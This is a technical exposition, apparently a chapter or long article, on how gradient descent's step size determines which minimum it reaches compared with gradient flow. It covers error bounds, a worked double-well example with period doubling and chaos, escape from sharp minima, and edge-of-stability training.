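A high start can have enough loss to cross the pass, so a sublevel set may not confine it. Sometimes a different region does. Deng, Bello and colleagues (2023), in *Global Optimality in Bivariate Gradient-based DAG Learning*, study how to infer the direction of influence between two variables. Their loss has two parameters,

g(x, y) = (μ/2)[(1 − ay)² + y² + (a − x)² + 1] + x²y²/2,

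and for small μ it has two minima and a saddle. They show that gradient flow never leaves a certain rectangle with the saddle at one corner, and that every path from inside it ends at the better minimum.

Gradient descent with small steps also stays in the rectangle. One update changes x to x(1 − η(μ + y²)) + ημa. When η is small enough that 1 − η(μ + y²) is positive, the new x increases with the old x and decreases with y. The saddle is a fixed point of the update, so a point with larger x and smaller y than the saddle gets a new x that is also larger than the saddle's. By the same reasoning, the new y is smaller than the saddle's.

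With a = 0.5 and μ = 0.005, the saddle is at about (0.114, 0.130) and has loss 0.0052. The start (0.5, 0.12) has a higher loss, 0.0065, but it lies in the rectangle. The step size that Deng and colleagues use, about 1.32 here, satisfies the condition, so gradient descent from this start reaches the better minimum.

Most losses offer no such convenient region. The general approach is to show that gradient descent stays close to the flow long enough to follow it below the pass. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, give a bound for this. Let φ(t) be the flow's path and θ(k) the iterates, and choose a time T and a tolerance ε. The bound uses three quantities, measured only within distance ε of the path up to time T:

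- L, a limit on the absolute value of the Hessian's eigenvalues;
- γ, a limit on the length of the gradient;
- m(t), a number at least as large as minus the lowest Hessian eigenvalue within ε of φ(t).

Let M(t) be the integral of m from 0 to t. Their Theorem 3 states that if, for every t between 0 and T, η stays below a common limit that is no larger than

[ε − e^(M(t)) ‖θ(0) − φ(0)‖] / [Lγ ∫₀ᵗ e^(M(t)−M(s)) ds],

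then ‖θ(k) − φ(kη)‖ ≤ ε for every step k up to T/η. In other words, η must be below the infimum of this expression over 0 < t ≤ T.

The formula follows from a simple account of how errors arise and grow. During a step, gradient descent keeps using the gradient from the start of the step. It moves at most ηγ in that time, so this gradient is out of date by at most Lγη. Meanwhile, the existing error e grows at a rate of at most m(t)e, because two nearby flow paths separate fastest along the direction of lowest curvature. Together,

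de/dt ≤ m(t)e + Lγη.

Solving this inequality and requiring e ≤ ε gives the theorem. The term with ‖θ(0) − φ(0)‖ allows the two methods to start at slightly different points. The integral in the denominator adds up all earlier errors, each multiplied by how much it has grown since. Negative curvature matters most because m appears in an exponential, while L and γ appear only as factors.

Corollary 4 replaces the path-dependent quantities with global ones. It assumes that the loss is never negative and that L limits the curvature everywhere. Let −m now be the lowest Hessian eigenvalue anywhere (strictly, the infimum), let d₀ = ‖θ(0) − φ(0)‖, and let

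c = 1/(√(2L³f(φ(0))) + L²ε).

The iterates stay within ε of the flow up to time T if

η < c(ε − d₀)|m| when m < 0,

η < c(ε − d₀)/T when m = 0,

η < c(ε − d₀e^(mT)) m/(e^(mT) − 1) when m > 0.

A negative m means the loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards by at least |m| in every direction. Old errors then fade as new ones are added, so one step size works for all time. When m = 0, the loss is convex but may have flat directions. Errors can accumulate, so the permitted step falls as 1/T. A positive m means the loss curves downwards somewhere, and the permitted step can shrink exponentially with time. If both methods start at the same point, going from T = 5 to T = 10 halves the limit for a convex loss but divides it by about 150 for a non-convex loss with m = 1.

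The exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Elkabetz and Cohen construct a loss whose path first crosses a region with curvature −a in one direction and −a/2 in another, where gradient descent picks up an error proportional to η. The path then enters a region with curvature −a in both directions, where the error grows as e^(at). They prove that if η is at least (10¹⁴/a)e^(−aT)ε, no iterate comes within ε of φ(T), for a range of times T that can be made arbitrarily long. Because of the factor 10¹⁴, the result rules out small steps only when aT is above roughly 30.

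### How small is small enough

The iterate only has to follow the flow until it enters a cell around the minimum. Suppose the start lies in the valley of an isolated minimum θ*, and let U be a cell around θ*. The flow reaches U after some finite time T, and a small ball around φ(T) also lies in U. By the error bound, a small enough η brings the iterate into that ball after about T/η steps. The iterate then stays in U by the cell argument, as long as η is also below 2/L in the cell. So every start inside a valley has a step size below which gradient descent reaches the same minimum as the flow. That is why gradient descent from 3.4 in the double well changed valleys with η = 0.1 but stayed in its starting valley with η = 0.01.

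A single step size, if small enough, takes every start in a given closed, bounded region inside the valley to the valley's minimum. As η goes to zero, any starts in the valley that still end up elsewhere must therefore lie ever closer to the rim or ever farther out towards infinity. Starts that converge to a strict saddle are a separate case, but they have measure zero for the flow and, by the theorem of Lee and colleagues, for gradient descent with η below 1/L.

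The step size usually has to be smaller for starting points nearer the rim, because their paths pass close to a saddle. Suppose the saddle has one negative eigenvalue, −m, and a path approaches it at a small distance δ from the rim. That distance grows as δe^(mt), so it reaches size 1 after a time of about ln(1/δ)/m. Errors grow by the same factor, e^(mt) = 1/δ, over that time. If gradient descent arrives near the saddle with an error of order η, the error has grown to order η/δ by the time it leaves. To stay on the correct side of the rim, gradient descent therefore needs η to be below some constant times δ.

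This is only an estimate because it treats the loss as quadratic near the saddle and leaves the constant unknown. It suggests that the exponential in Corollary 4 matters less than it appears to for which valley an iterate reaches. A starting point half as far from the rim needs about half the step size to stay in its valley, and within a bounded region, the volume of starting points that lead to the wrong valley should be roughly proportional to the step size η.

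A saddle with a curved rim shows the effect:

f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 − x²y.

Starting points above the rim move towards large positive y, and those below it move towards large negative y. Near the origin, the flow's rim is approximately y = −x²/3. To find the rim for gradient descent, we look for a curve y = −qx² that the update maps to itself. To leading order, the update multiplies x by 1 − η and changes y to (1 + η)y + ηx². This gives q(1 − η)² = q(1 + η) − η, so q = 1/(3 − η). The rim for gradient descent therefore differs from the flow's by about ηx²/9.

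The start (0.3, −0.0315) is just below the flow's rim, so the flow carries it down. Gradient descent with η = 0.3 moves it up instead, and y becomes positive on the fourth step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves it down, as the flow does.

Symmetry can remove this shift. In the two-weight loss (vw − 1)², each step multiplies v + w by 1 − 2η(vw − 1). This factor is positive near the rim v + w = 0, so the iterate stays on the same side for that step, however close to the rim it is. In the double well, the rim between the minima is a point of zero gradient, so it stays in place at every step size.

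In Villatoro's grid, the disagreements lie near the rim for step sizes up to 1.5, which fits the estimate. The counts, about 3 starts at η = 0.5 and 10 at η = 1, are too small to test whether the number of disagreements is proportional to η. Villatoro lists bounding the disagreement above the pass as an open problem for these networks.

### The first correction for finite steps

Gradient descent with a finite step follows a slightly different loss more closely than the original one. Barrett and Dherin derived this correction in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2021). The modified loss is

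f̃(θ) = f(θ) + (η/4)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The extra term comes from comparing one step with the flow over a time η. The flow on f moves from θ to

θ − η∇f + (η²/2)H∇f + …,

where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent has only the first two terms. Adding −(η/2)H∇f to the flow's velocity cancels the third, and since H∇f is half the gradient of ‖∇f‖², the new velocity is exactly −∇f̃.

In the earlier bowl example with η = 0.1, gradient descent ended at 0.3487 and the flow at 0.3679. The modified flow ends at 0.3499, so the correction removes over 90% of the error. Making η ten times smaller now makes the remaining error about a hundred times smaller.

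The correction leaves the heights of minima and passes unchanged, because the gradient is zero there. It also creates no new points of zero gradient if every Hessian eigenvalue is above −2/η. This follows from ∇f̃ = (I + (η/2)H)∇f, where the matrix in brackets is then invertible. Under the same condition, the modified flow always lowers the original loss f:

df/dt = −∇f·(I + (η/2)H)∇f < 0 wherever ∇f is not zero.

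The iterate therefore cannot leave a cell below the pass. Where the loss is higher than at the pass, the step size can bend the basin boundary. In the saddle example, the modified loss gives the same boundary shift of ηx²/9 to first order. Iterates that start between the old and new boundaries end up in a different valley.

The correction also changes the end point within a flat valley. In the two-weight example, the modified flow makes v² − w² decay at rate 4η(vw − 1)². Over a time η, this decay matches, to leading order, the factor 1 − 4η²(vw − 1)² by which one step of gradient descent multiplies v² − w². Since sharpness on the curve vw = 1 is lowest where v² = w², the decay leads to a flatter minimum than the unmodified flow would reach.

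The modified loss cannot show gradient descent leaving a sharp minimum because of its step size. At a minimum, a positive Hessian eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 + ηλ/2), which is still positive. The minimum therefore attracts the modified flow at any step size, but gradient descent moves away from the bottom of a bowl with curvature above 2/η. The correction is also a small-step approximation over a fixed time, so it does not by itself determine which minimum gradient descent reaches from a start very close to the basin's boundary.

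### What happens in neural networks

Corollary 4 gives no useful step size for deep networks, because their losses can have arbitrarily strong downward curvature. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that this curvature is unbounded for networks with at least three layers under mild conditions. But the bound in Theorem 3 depends only on curvature near the path, which can be much milder. When the weights start near zero, the flow keeps those of different layers balanced in size. For linear networks, Elkabetz and Cohen show that this balance bounds the downward curvature along the path, and that that bound approaches zero as the path nears a global minimum.

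For linear networks with one output, they combine this result with Theorem 3 to prove that, if the step is small enough, gradient descent from a random, balanced start near zero comes within any chosen tolerance of the minimum loss with probability one. For three layers, a starting product of weight matrices of size 0.2, a tolerance of 0.01 and a start that does not point away from the target, their formula permits a step of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

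Their experiments suggested that much larger steps also stay close to the flow. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using the full gradient. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 50 units each, with either linear or rectified linear units. They compared a run at η = 0.001 with runs at step sizes 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, matching the iterates by elapsed time. The distances between runs were small compared with the distance each had travelled from the start. Convolutional networks gave similar results.

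These runs show that the usual bounds can be far too cautious, but they cover only small networks and step sizes up to 0.001. They also measured distances and losses, not which valley the iterate was in, so a start near a rim could still have behaved differently. In the same year, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that, at ordinary step sizes, sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η. The condition η < 2/L then fails, and the cell argument no longer guarantees that the iterate stays in its valley.

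## A worked example: two valleys at every step size

The double well f(u) = (u² − 1)²/4 is simple enough to find where gradient descent ends for every start and every step size. One step moves u to

G(u) = (1 + η)u − ηu³ = u[1 − η(u² − 1)].

Since G(−u) = −G(u), the negative side mirrors the positive side, so we only need to follow positive starts. Gradient flow takes all of them to +1.

The bracket shows what a single step does. It falls as u grows, reaching 0 at a and −1 at b, where

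a = √((1 + η)/η) and b = √((2 + η)/η).

Below a, the bracket is positive, so the iterate stays on the positive side. Between a and b, the iterate jumps to the negative side and lands closer to 0. An iterate that starts at exactly b alternates between b and −b. Beyond b, the iterate changes sign and moves farther from 0 at every step, so it diverges.

### Step sizes below 1

For η below 1, every start between 0 and a reaches +1. The first of the proof's two parts shows that the iterate never leaves this interval. G is largest on the interval at a/√3, where it equals 2(1 + η)a/(3√3). For η below 1 this is less than 0.77a, so the next iterate is also between 0 and a.

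The second part rules out endless oscillation. A standard theorem states that if a continuous map takes a closed interval into itself and has no two-cycle, its iterates always converge to a fixed point. A two-cycle is a pair of different points p and q with G(p) = q and G(q) = p. Adding and subtracting these two equations, and cancelling p + q and p − q, gives

p² − pq + q² = 1 and p² + pq + q² = 1 + 2/η.

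Therefore pq = 1/η and (p − q)² = 1 − 1/η. A square cannot be negative, so there is no two-cycle when η is below 1. The only fixed points between 0 and a are 0 and +1. Near 0, each step multiplies u by about 1 + η, so an iterate can converge to 0 only by landing on it exactly. Every start in the interval that never lands on 0 converges to +1.

Starting points between a and b land between −b and 0. Those that land above −a converge to −1, and those that land below −a jump back to the positive side. The next edge after a is therefore c₂, where G(c₂) = −a, followed by c₃, where G(c₃) = −c₂, and so on. For η = 0.1, the edges are as follows.

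| Start | Sign changes | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.317 (a) | 0 | +1 |
| 3.317 to 4.321 | 1 | −1 |
| 4.321 to 4.532 | 2 | +1 |
| 4.532 to 4.573 | 3 | −1 |
| further intervals up to 4.583 (b) | 4, 5, 6, … | alternating |
| above 4.583 | endless | diverges |

Infinitely many intervals accumulate at b. The slope of G at b is −(5 + 2η), so with η = 0.1 each interval close to b is about 1/5.2 as long as the one before. We therefore need to know a start near 4.58 to several decimal places to predict where it ends up. On a line, the edges of the intervals form a simple sequence of points, but in more dimensions the boundary can be fractal, as Liang and Montúfar show.

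Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, finds the same a and b by following u² instead of u, and concludes that every nonzero start between −b and b reaches one of the minima. But the edges are exceptions, because a start at a, c₂ or c₃ lands exactly on 0. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, prove the result for almost every start, which allows for these exceptions.

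Both a and b grow without limit as η goes to 0. They are about 10.0 and 14.2 at η = 0.01, and about 100 and 141 at η = 0.0001. For any bounded region, gradient descent with a small enough step size therefore takes every starting point to the same place as gradient flow.

### The start at 2

Solving u < a for η gives a limit on the step size for a start at u. If u is above √2, the start stays on its own side when η is below 1/(u² − 1) and diverges when η is above 2/(u² − 1). For u = 2, these limits are 1/3 and 2/3. The first step from 2 lands at 2 − 6η, which is 0 at the first limit and −2 at the second.

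| η | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.258 | 0.330 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.65 | −1.9 | 1.323 | 0.677 | +1 |
| 0.66 | −1.96 | 1.716 | −0.486 | −1 |
| 0.7 | −2.2 | 3.714 | −29.5 | diverges |

As η increases, the iterate's destination changes from +1 to −1 at η = 1/3, back to +1 at about 0.605, and to −1 again at about 0.657. It changes infinitely many more times before η reaches 2/3, because b moves down towards 2 and all the narrow intervals below b pass over the starting point.

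A bound on curvature proves that only some of the safe step sizes are safe. The loss at the starting point 2 is 2.25, nine times the height of the pass, so the argument for cells below the pass does not apply, but a similar one works in one dimension. The curvature is 3u² − 1, which is at most 11 between 0 and 2. The slope is zero at 1, so at distance d from 1 the size of the slope is at most 11d. If η is below 2/11, each step moves towards +1 and is shorter than 2d, so it ends closer to +1 than it began, and an iterate that starts at 2 never reaches 0.

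This guarantees η up to 2/11 ≈ 0.18, while the true limit is 1/3 ≈ 0.33. They differ because the curvature is 11 only at u = 2. Its average between 1 and 2 is 6, which gives the true limit of 2/6. The gap is wider for starts below the pass, between 0 and √2. The cell argument covers these only for η below 0.4, but they all reach +1 for every η below 1, because a is then above √2.

*Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for a method that climbs a surface with two peaks. In its example, the general bound rules out a jump from one peak's region to the other's for step sizes below about 0.011. A direct estimate of the slopes shows that such a jump requires a step size of at least 0.032.

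The start at 2 also shows that a falling loss does not keep gradient descent in its valley. With η = 0.65 the iterate changes sides twice, yet the loss falls at every step, from 2.25 to 1.70, 0.14, 0.07 and so on. Hofmann works out when this happens by following r = u² − 1. The loss is r²/4, and one step multiplies r by

q(r) = η²r² + (η² − 2η)r + 1 − 2η.

The loss falls whenever q is between −1 and 1. For starts below b, q never exceeds 1, and its lowest value is −η − η²/4, which is at least −1 when η is at most 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828. Up to this step size, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step from every start below b, including those that end in the other valley.

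For step sizes between 0.828 and 1, the loss can rise temporarily, though almost every start below b still converges. With η = 0.95, a start at 1.246 moves to 0.592, and the loss rises from 0.076 to 0.105. The iterates stay positive and converge to +1. A change of valley and a rise in loss can therefore each occur without the other.

### Oscillation inside one valley

Near +1, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by about G′(1) = 1 − 2η. This factor reaches −1 at η = 1, where the minimum's sharpness of 2 equals the general stability threshold 2/η. When η > 1, iterates that come close to +1 move away again.

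They do not go far. The equations that ruled out a two-cycle below 1 now have a solution,

p, q = ½[√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)].

With η = 1.1 the iterate ends up alternating between about 0.815 and 1.116. In an exact parabola it would move outwards without limit, but the curvature of the double well changes with position. The sharpness is 0.99 at the inner point, below the threshold 2/η ≈ 1.82, and 2.74 at the outer point, above it. Hofmann proves that the sharpness is below the threshold at the inner point and above it at the outer point for every η above 1.

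Chen and Bruna show that a minimum of a one-parameter loss has such cycles at step sizes just above its threshold if the third derivative there is not zero and 3(f‴)² is larger than f″f⁗. The minimum at +1 meets both conditions, since 3(f‴)² is 108 and f″f⁗ is 12. A parabola does not, because its third derivative is zero.

The two-cycle attracts nearby iterates as long as the product of the slopes of G at its two points is between −1 and 1. Since G′(u) = 1 + η − 3ηu², p² + q² = 1 + 1/η and pq = 1/η, the product is

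G′(p)G′(q) = (1 + η)² − 3(1 + η)² + 9 = 9 − 2(1 + η)².

It equals 1 at η = 1 and falls to −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, where the two-cycle stops attracting and an attracting cycle of four points replaces it. Cycles of 8, 16 and 32 points follow as the step size increases. The gaps between these doublings shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669, as they do in many other maps. In Hofmann's numerical solutions, the sequence ends at η ≈ 1.3023.

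Beyond that value, the motion is chaotic for many step sizes, meaning that it never repeats and tiny differences between two starting points grow until the iterates are unrelated. For other step sizes in this range, the iterate still settles into a cycle. Chen and colleagues use a definition of chaos that requires cycles of every length. They prove that chaos in this sense begins between η = 1 and η = 2 but do not find the exact value.

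A theorem by David Singer implies that every attracting cycle of G attracts at least one of G's two turning points, a/√3 and −a/√3. So G has at most two attracting cycles, and a computer can find them all by iterating G from these two points.

### From one valley to both

Neither oscillation nor chaos makes the iterate leave its valley. As long as the highest value of G between 0 and a is no more than a, an iterate that starts there stays there. That highest value is 2(1 + η)a/(3√3), so the condition is

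η ≤ 3√3/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598.

For step sizes between 1 and 1.598, the iterate no longer converges to a minimum but ends up oscillating on one side. The edges a, c₂, c₃ and so on still divide the starting points in the same way, but now they determine which side the iterate oscillates on.

When η is above 1.598, one step can move an iterate from below a to above it, and the next step makes it negative. With η = 1.5, an iterate at 0.73 moves to 1.241, just below a ≈ 1.291, and then back to 0.234. With η = 1.7, an iterate at 0.73 moves to 1.310, above a ≈ 1.260, and then to −0.283. By symmetry, it can later return the same way, so it hops between the two valleys.

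Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, ran gradient descent on the same loss and recorded the step size η at which each kind of motion appeared. Farid gives most of these values as η times the curvature at the minimum. That curvature is 2, so the table divides those values by 2. The middle column's values for the eight-point cycle and the end of the doublings are Hofmann's numerical ones.

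| Change | Calculated η | Farid's η |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loses stability, two-cycle appears | 1 | 1 |
| Four-point cycle appears | √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236 | about 1.24 |
| Eight-point cycle appears | 1.288 | near 1.29 |
| Doublings end | 1.302 | no cycle of up to 64 points from about 1.31 |
| Iterates hop between valleys | 3√3/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598 | near 1.6 |

The two agree to within the precision of Farid's figures. So in this loss, gradient descent started near a minimum first leaves the valley at a step size about 60% larger than the one at which the minimum loses stability. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports the same order of events for a broad bowl covered with small ripples. As the step size grows, the iterate goes through period doubling and then chaos within each ripple before it can escape.

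If an iterate keeps hopping between valleys at a fixed step size, reducing the step size makes it settle in one. The teaching page *Choice of step-size* illustrates this on a loss with two unequal minima. A small step size leads to the worse minimum, while a large one carries the iterate into the valley of the better minimum but keeps it oscillating there. The page recommends shrinking the step size slowly to damp the oscillation.

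In the double well, such a reduction decides the valley when η falls below 1.598. Because a grows as η falls, an iterate between 0 and a stays positive from then on. It is still oscillating at that point, and it settles at +1 only after η has fallen to 1 or less. The valley therefore depends on which side of 0 the iterate is on when η passes 1.598. The double well has equal minima and mirror symmetry, so this procedure favours neither valley.

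### Divergence above 2

Iterates that hop between the valleys stay bounded as long as no start between −b and b can land outside that range. A start that lands exactly on b satisfies G(u) = b. One solution is −b, and dividing it out leaves

u² − bu + 1/η = 0, with solutions u = ½[b ± √(1 − 2/η)].

For η below 2, the square root is not real, so no positive start below b reaches b. At η = 2, the two solutions meet at a/√3. For η above 2, they separate, and every start between them jumps beyond b and diverges. At η = 2.1, this interval runs from about 0.590 to 0.808. A start at 0.7, well inside the positive valley, moves to 1.45, then to −1.90 and then to 8.59.

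The case η = 2 has an exact solution. Writing u = √2 sin φ turns the update into

√2 sin φ → √2 sin 3φ,

so each step triples the angle φ. Two starts whose angles differ by a millionth are completely out of step after about 13 steps, because 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. All iterates remain between −√2 and √2, but predicting which side one will be on after n steps requires knowing its starting angle to an accuracy of about 3⁻ⁿ.

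Above 2, the gap and its mirror image remove two pieces from the range between −b and b. Each of the three remaining intervals maps onto the whole range in one step, so each contains smaller gaps of starts that leave one step later, and the pattern repeats at every later step. For cubic maps of this kind, Milnor's *Remarks on Iterated Cubic Maps* describes the starts that remain as a Cantor set, which has infinitely many separate points and total length zero. Both minima belong to it, because a start exactly on a minimum never moves. Chen and colleagues prove that a random start diverges with probability one.

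The two-weight loss, halved to (vw − 1)²/2, has the same thresholds because its update exactly matches that of the double well when the weights are equal. In Hofmann's simulations with η between 1 and 2, bounded runs that start with unequal weights approach the line v = w, where they follow the double well's oscillating and chaotic motion.

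## How large steps make gradient descent leave a valley

A minimum can hold gradient descent only if it is flat enough for the step size. Close to a minimum θ*, the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian at the minimum. One step therefore changes the error e = θ − θ* to

e⁺ ≈ (I − ηH)e.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. As in the one-parameter bowl, the error shrinks when λ is between 0 and 2/η, and it changes sign and grows at every step when λ is above 2/η. For example, η = 1 and λ = 2.5 give a factor of −1.5, which turns an error of 0.01 into about 0.58 in ten steps.

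A minimum repels nearby iterates if the error grows in even one direction, so its sharpness must be below the stability threshold 2/η for it to attract them. Above the threshold, gradient descent can still converge to the minimum if the starting point has no error in the growing directions, or if a step happens to land exactly on the minimum. For almost every η, such starting points have measure zero, by the same argument that shows gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle.

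A curve of minima can be stable in one part and unstable in another. Gonon, Mușat, Maass Martinez and Boumal (2026) work this out for the two-weight loss (vw − 1)²/2 in *a phase portrait of gradient descent on a 1-hidden linear neuron*. On the curve of minima vw = 1, the sharpness is v² + w², which is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. The minimum (2, ½) has sharpness 4.25, so it attracts nearby iterates at η = 0.4, where the threshold is 5, but repels them at η = 0.5, where the threshold is 4. As η rises towards 1, the attracting part of the curve shrinks to the point (1, 1), and above 1 no minimum attracts nearby iterates. This calculation identifies the possible end points, but Gonon and colleagues stress that the earlier part of the run decides which one the iterate reaches.

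An iterate can stay in the valley even when a minimum repels it. On this curve it can move to a flatter minimum in the same valley, and in the double well it keeps oscillating on one side unless η exceeds 1.598.

### Expulsion and skipping

Large steps can push an iterate away from a sharp minimum it has reached, or carry it over a narrow valley so that it never lands near the bottom. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) constructs a loss with one parameter u that shows both effects.

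The loss is 20u² except in two places. One is a sharp pocket between 2 and 3, whose minimum at 2.5 has curvature 2040, while the surrounding curvature is 40. The other is a notch between 8.4 and 8.6, with almost vertical sides and a flat floor. The gradient on the floor is zero, so an iterate that lands there never leaves, whatever the step size. Under gradient flow, every starting point above 8.6 leads to the notch, and every starting point between 3 and 8.4 leads to the pocket.

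Outside the pocket and the notch, each step multiplies u by 1 − 40η. With η = 0.001, a start at 10 moves to 9.60, 9.22, 8.85 and 8.49, where the notch catches it. With η = 0.01, the same start follows the sequence

10, 6, 3.6, 2.16, 4.25, 2.55, 1.53, 0.92, …

and converges to 0. The first step skips the notch. The iterate then lands in the pocket twice, at 2.16 and 2.55, but the pocket's curvature is about ten times the stability threshold of 200, so each time the next step throws it out.

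Skipping depends on the length of a step relative to the width of the valley. At η = 0.0001, steps near the notch are shorter than its width, so every run that starts above the notch gets trapped in it. If the starting points are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 58% of these runs get trapped at η = 0.001 and about 5% at η = 0.01. Expulsion depends on curvature instead, so it cannot remove an iterate from the flat floor of the notch.

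### When expulsion leads to a better minimum

Mohtashami and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent leaves a sharp local minimum θ† and moves towards a global minimum θ*. Their conditions use one-point strong convexity. A loss has this property towards a point p, with strength μ, if

∇f(θ)·(θ − p) ≥ μ‖θ − p‖²

throughout a region. Moving downhill then always brings the iterate closer to p, at least for small steps. Their Lemma 1 has four conditions:

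- In a region M of diameter r around θ†, the loss is one-point strongly convex towards θ† with strength μ†.
- Around M, out to a distance of r√(η²L_g² − 3) from θ†, the loss is one-point strongly convex towards θ* with strength μ*. The curvature there is at most L, while L_g is a larger limit that also covers M.
- The local minimum is sharp compared with its surroundings: μ† > 2L²/μ*.
- The distance from θ† to θ* is at least r(1 + √((η²L_g² − 3)(1 − ημ*)))/(1 − √(1 − ημ*)).

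The step size must satisfy 2/μ† < η ≤ μ*/L². The third condition ensures that such step sizes exist.

At a point in M at distance d from θ†, the gradient has length at least μ†d, so the step has length at least ημ†d, which is more than 2d. A step that long ends farther than d from θ†, whatever its direction. The distance therefore grows by a factor of at least ημ† − 1 per step until the iterate leaves M, unless it lands exactly on θ†.

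The limit L_g ensures that the iterate lands within the surrounding region. From there, the next step multiplies the iterate's squared distance to θ* by at most 1 − ημ*. Because θ* is far away, this brings the iterate closer to θ* than any point of M. If the loss is one-point strongly convex towards θ* everywhere outside M, with the same μ* and L, the iterate never returns to M and converges to θ*. If η is below μ†/L_g², gradient descent started near θ† converges to θ† instead.

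Few losses come close to meeting these conditions. The loss must rise steeply from θ† in every direction, but neural network minima usually have a few sharp directions and many nearly flat ones. If the surroundings form a round bowl, μ* equals L and μ† only has to exceed 2L, but if L is 100 times μ*, μ† has to exceed 200L. The distance condition matters too, because when the sharp region lies at the bottom of a wide bowl, gradient descent keeps leaving it and coming back.

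Taken literally, the conditions conflict. On the straight line from θ† to θ*, the loss must rise up to the edge of M and fall immediately beyond it, with a slope bounded away from zero on both sides, which is impossible if the gradient is continuous. The proof still works for a loss with a kink along the edge of M, provided the limits on the gradient hold separately on each side. Mohtashami and colleagues do not claim that neural networks belong to their class of functions.

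### The chance of missing a small region

For skipping, Mohtashami and colleagues bound the probability that gradient descent ever lands in a small region X. The start is uniformly random in a set W, the curvature outside X is at most L, and η is at most 1/(2L). The factors 1 − ηλ are then at least ½, so one step shrinks a volume in d dimensions by a factor of at most 2^d. The starts that first land in X after t steps therefore have at most 2^(td) times the volume of X. Adding up the steps from 0 to T gives

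P(landing in X within T steps) ≤ 2^((T+1)d) · vol(X)/vol(W).

If X has the same shape as W but is ρ times as wide, the bound becomes (2^(T+1)ρ)^d. For T = 10, the bound is informative only if X is less than 1/2,048 as wide as W. When it is, the bound falls quickly as the number of parameters grows.

The bound worsens with every step, but only a limited number of steps matter if the loss outside X is one-point strongly convex towards θ* and η is also at most μ*/L². Let r_W be the distance from θ* to the farthest start and c_X the distance from θ* to the nearest point of X. After

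T₀ = 2 ln(r_W/c_X)/|ln(1 − ημ*)|

steps, the iterate is closer to θ* than X is and can no longer land there. (The published formula lacks the 2, because the proof mixes distances with squared distances.) A larger η makes T₀ smaller, which leaves fewer chances to land in X.

### Two experiments on a network

Mohtashami and colleagues also trained the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They left out batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal signals.

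Their first experiment separates the effect of step size from that of noise. A larger step size normally also amplifies minibatch noise, so a better result could come from either. To keep the noise strong at a small step size, they used each minibatch for ten steps in a row. If the noise of a minibatch barely changes over those steps, ten steps of size 0.001 add up to the same random displacement as one step of size 0.01.

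| Run | Step size | Steps per minibatch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large steps | 0.01 | 1 | 200 |
| Small steps | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Small steps with repeats | 0.001 | 10 | 200, then 10 without repeats |

An epoch is one pass through the data, so both small-step runs took about ten times as many steps as the large-step run. All runs used momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, which slightly shrinks the weights at each step. The step size dropped tenfold three times during training. On average over three runs, large steps gave the best model and small steps the worst, with the repeats in between. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, a comparable dataset with 100 classes.

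With step sizes of 0.05 and 0.005 and no momentum or weight decay, the larger step again gave higher accuracy, but repeating minibatches brought no improvement. This suggests that step size has an effect beyond amplifying noise. The evidence is not conclusive, because the repeats match the noise only approximately and because accuracy does not show whether the runs ended in different valleys.

The second experiment removed the noise. Mohtashami and colleagues first trained for 20 epochs at step size 0.001, with ten steps per minibatch, to get close to a minimum that small steps would find. They then ran gradient descent from there on the full data, without momentum, at step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01. With the larger step size, the loss rose sharply at first, and the path turned in a different direction from the small-step run. After 400 steps they reduced the step size back to 0.001, and the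 iterate continued in the new direction. They interpret this as an escape from a sharp region.

### Why training usually does not fly apart

In 2021 experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, training continued after the sharpness reached 2/η. The sharpness then hovered near this threshold, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

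In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe a typical run in which they trained a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, on part of CIFAR-10 with the full gradient and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900. The iterate then oscillated more and more widely along the top eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200, the oscillation died down, and the cycle began again. They note that theory does not yet explain why sharpness rises.

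Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the oscillation lowers the sharpness. Let S(θ) be the sharpness and u the top eigenvector, of length 1. At a displacement x along u, the gradient is approximately

∇f(θ + xu) ≈ ∇f(θ) + xS(θ)u + (x²/2)∇S(θ).

The second term drives the oscillation and changes sign with x. The third term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each gradient descent step subtracts this term, which moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces sharpness.

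Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇f·∇S measure how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². In a simplified form, the motion is

x⁺ = −(1 + ηs)x,

s⁺ = s + η(α − βx²/2).

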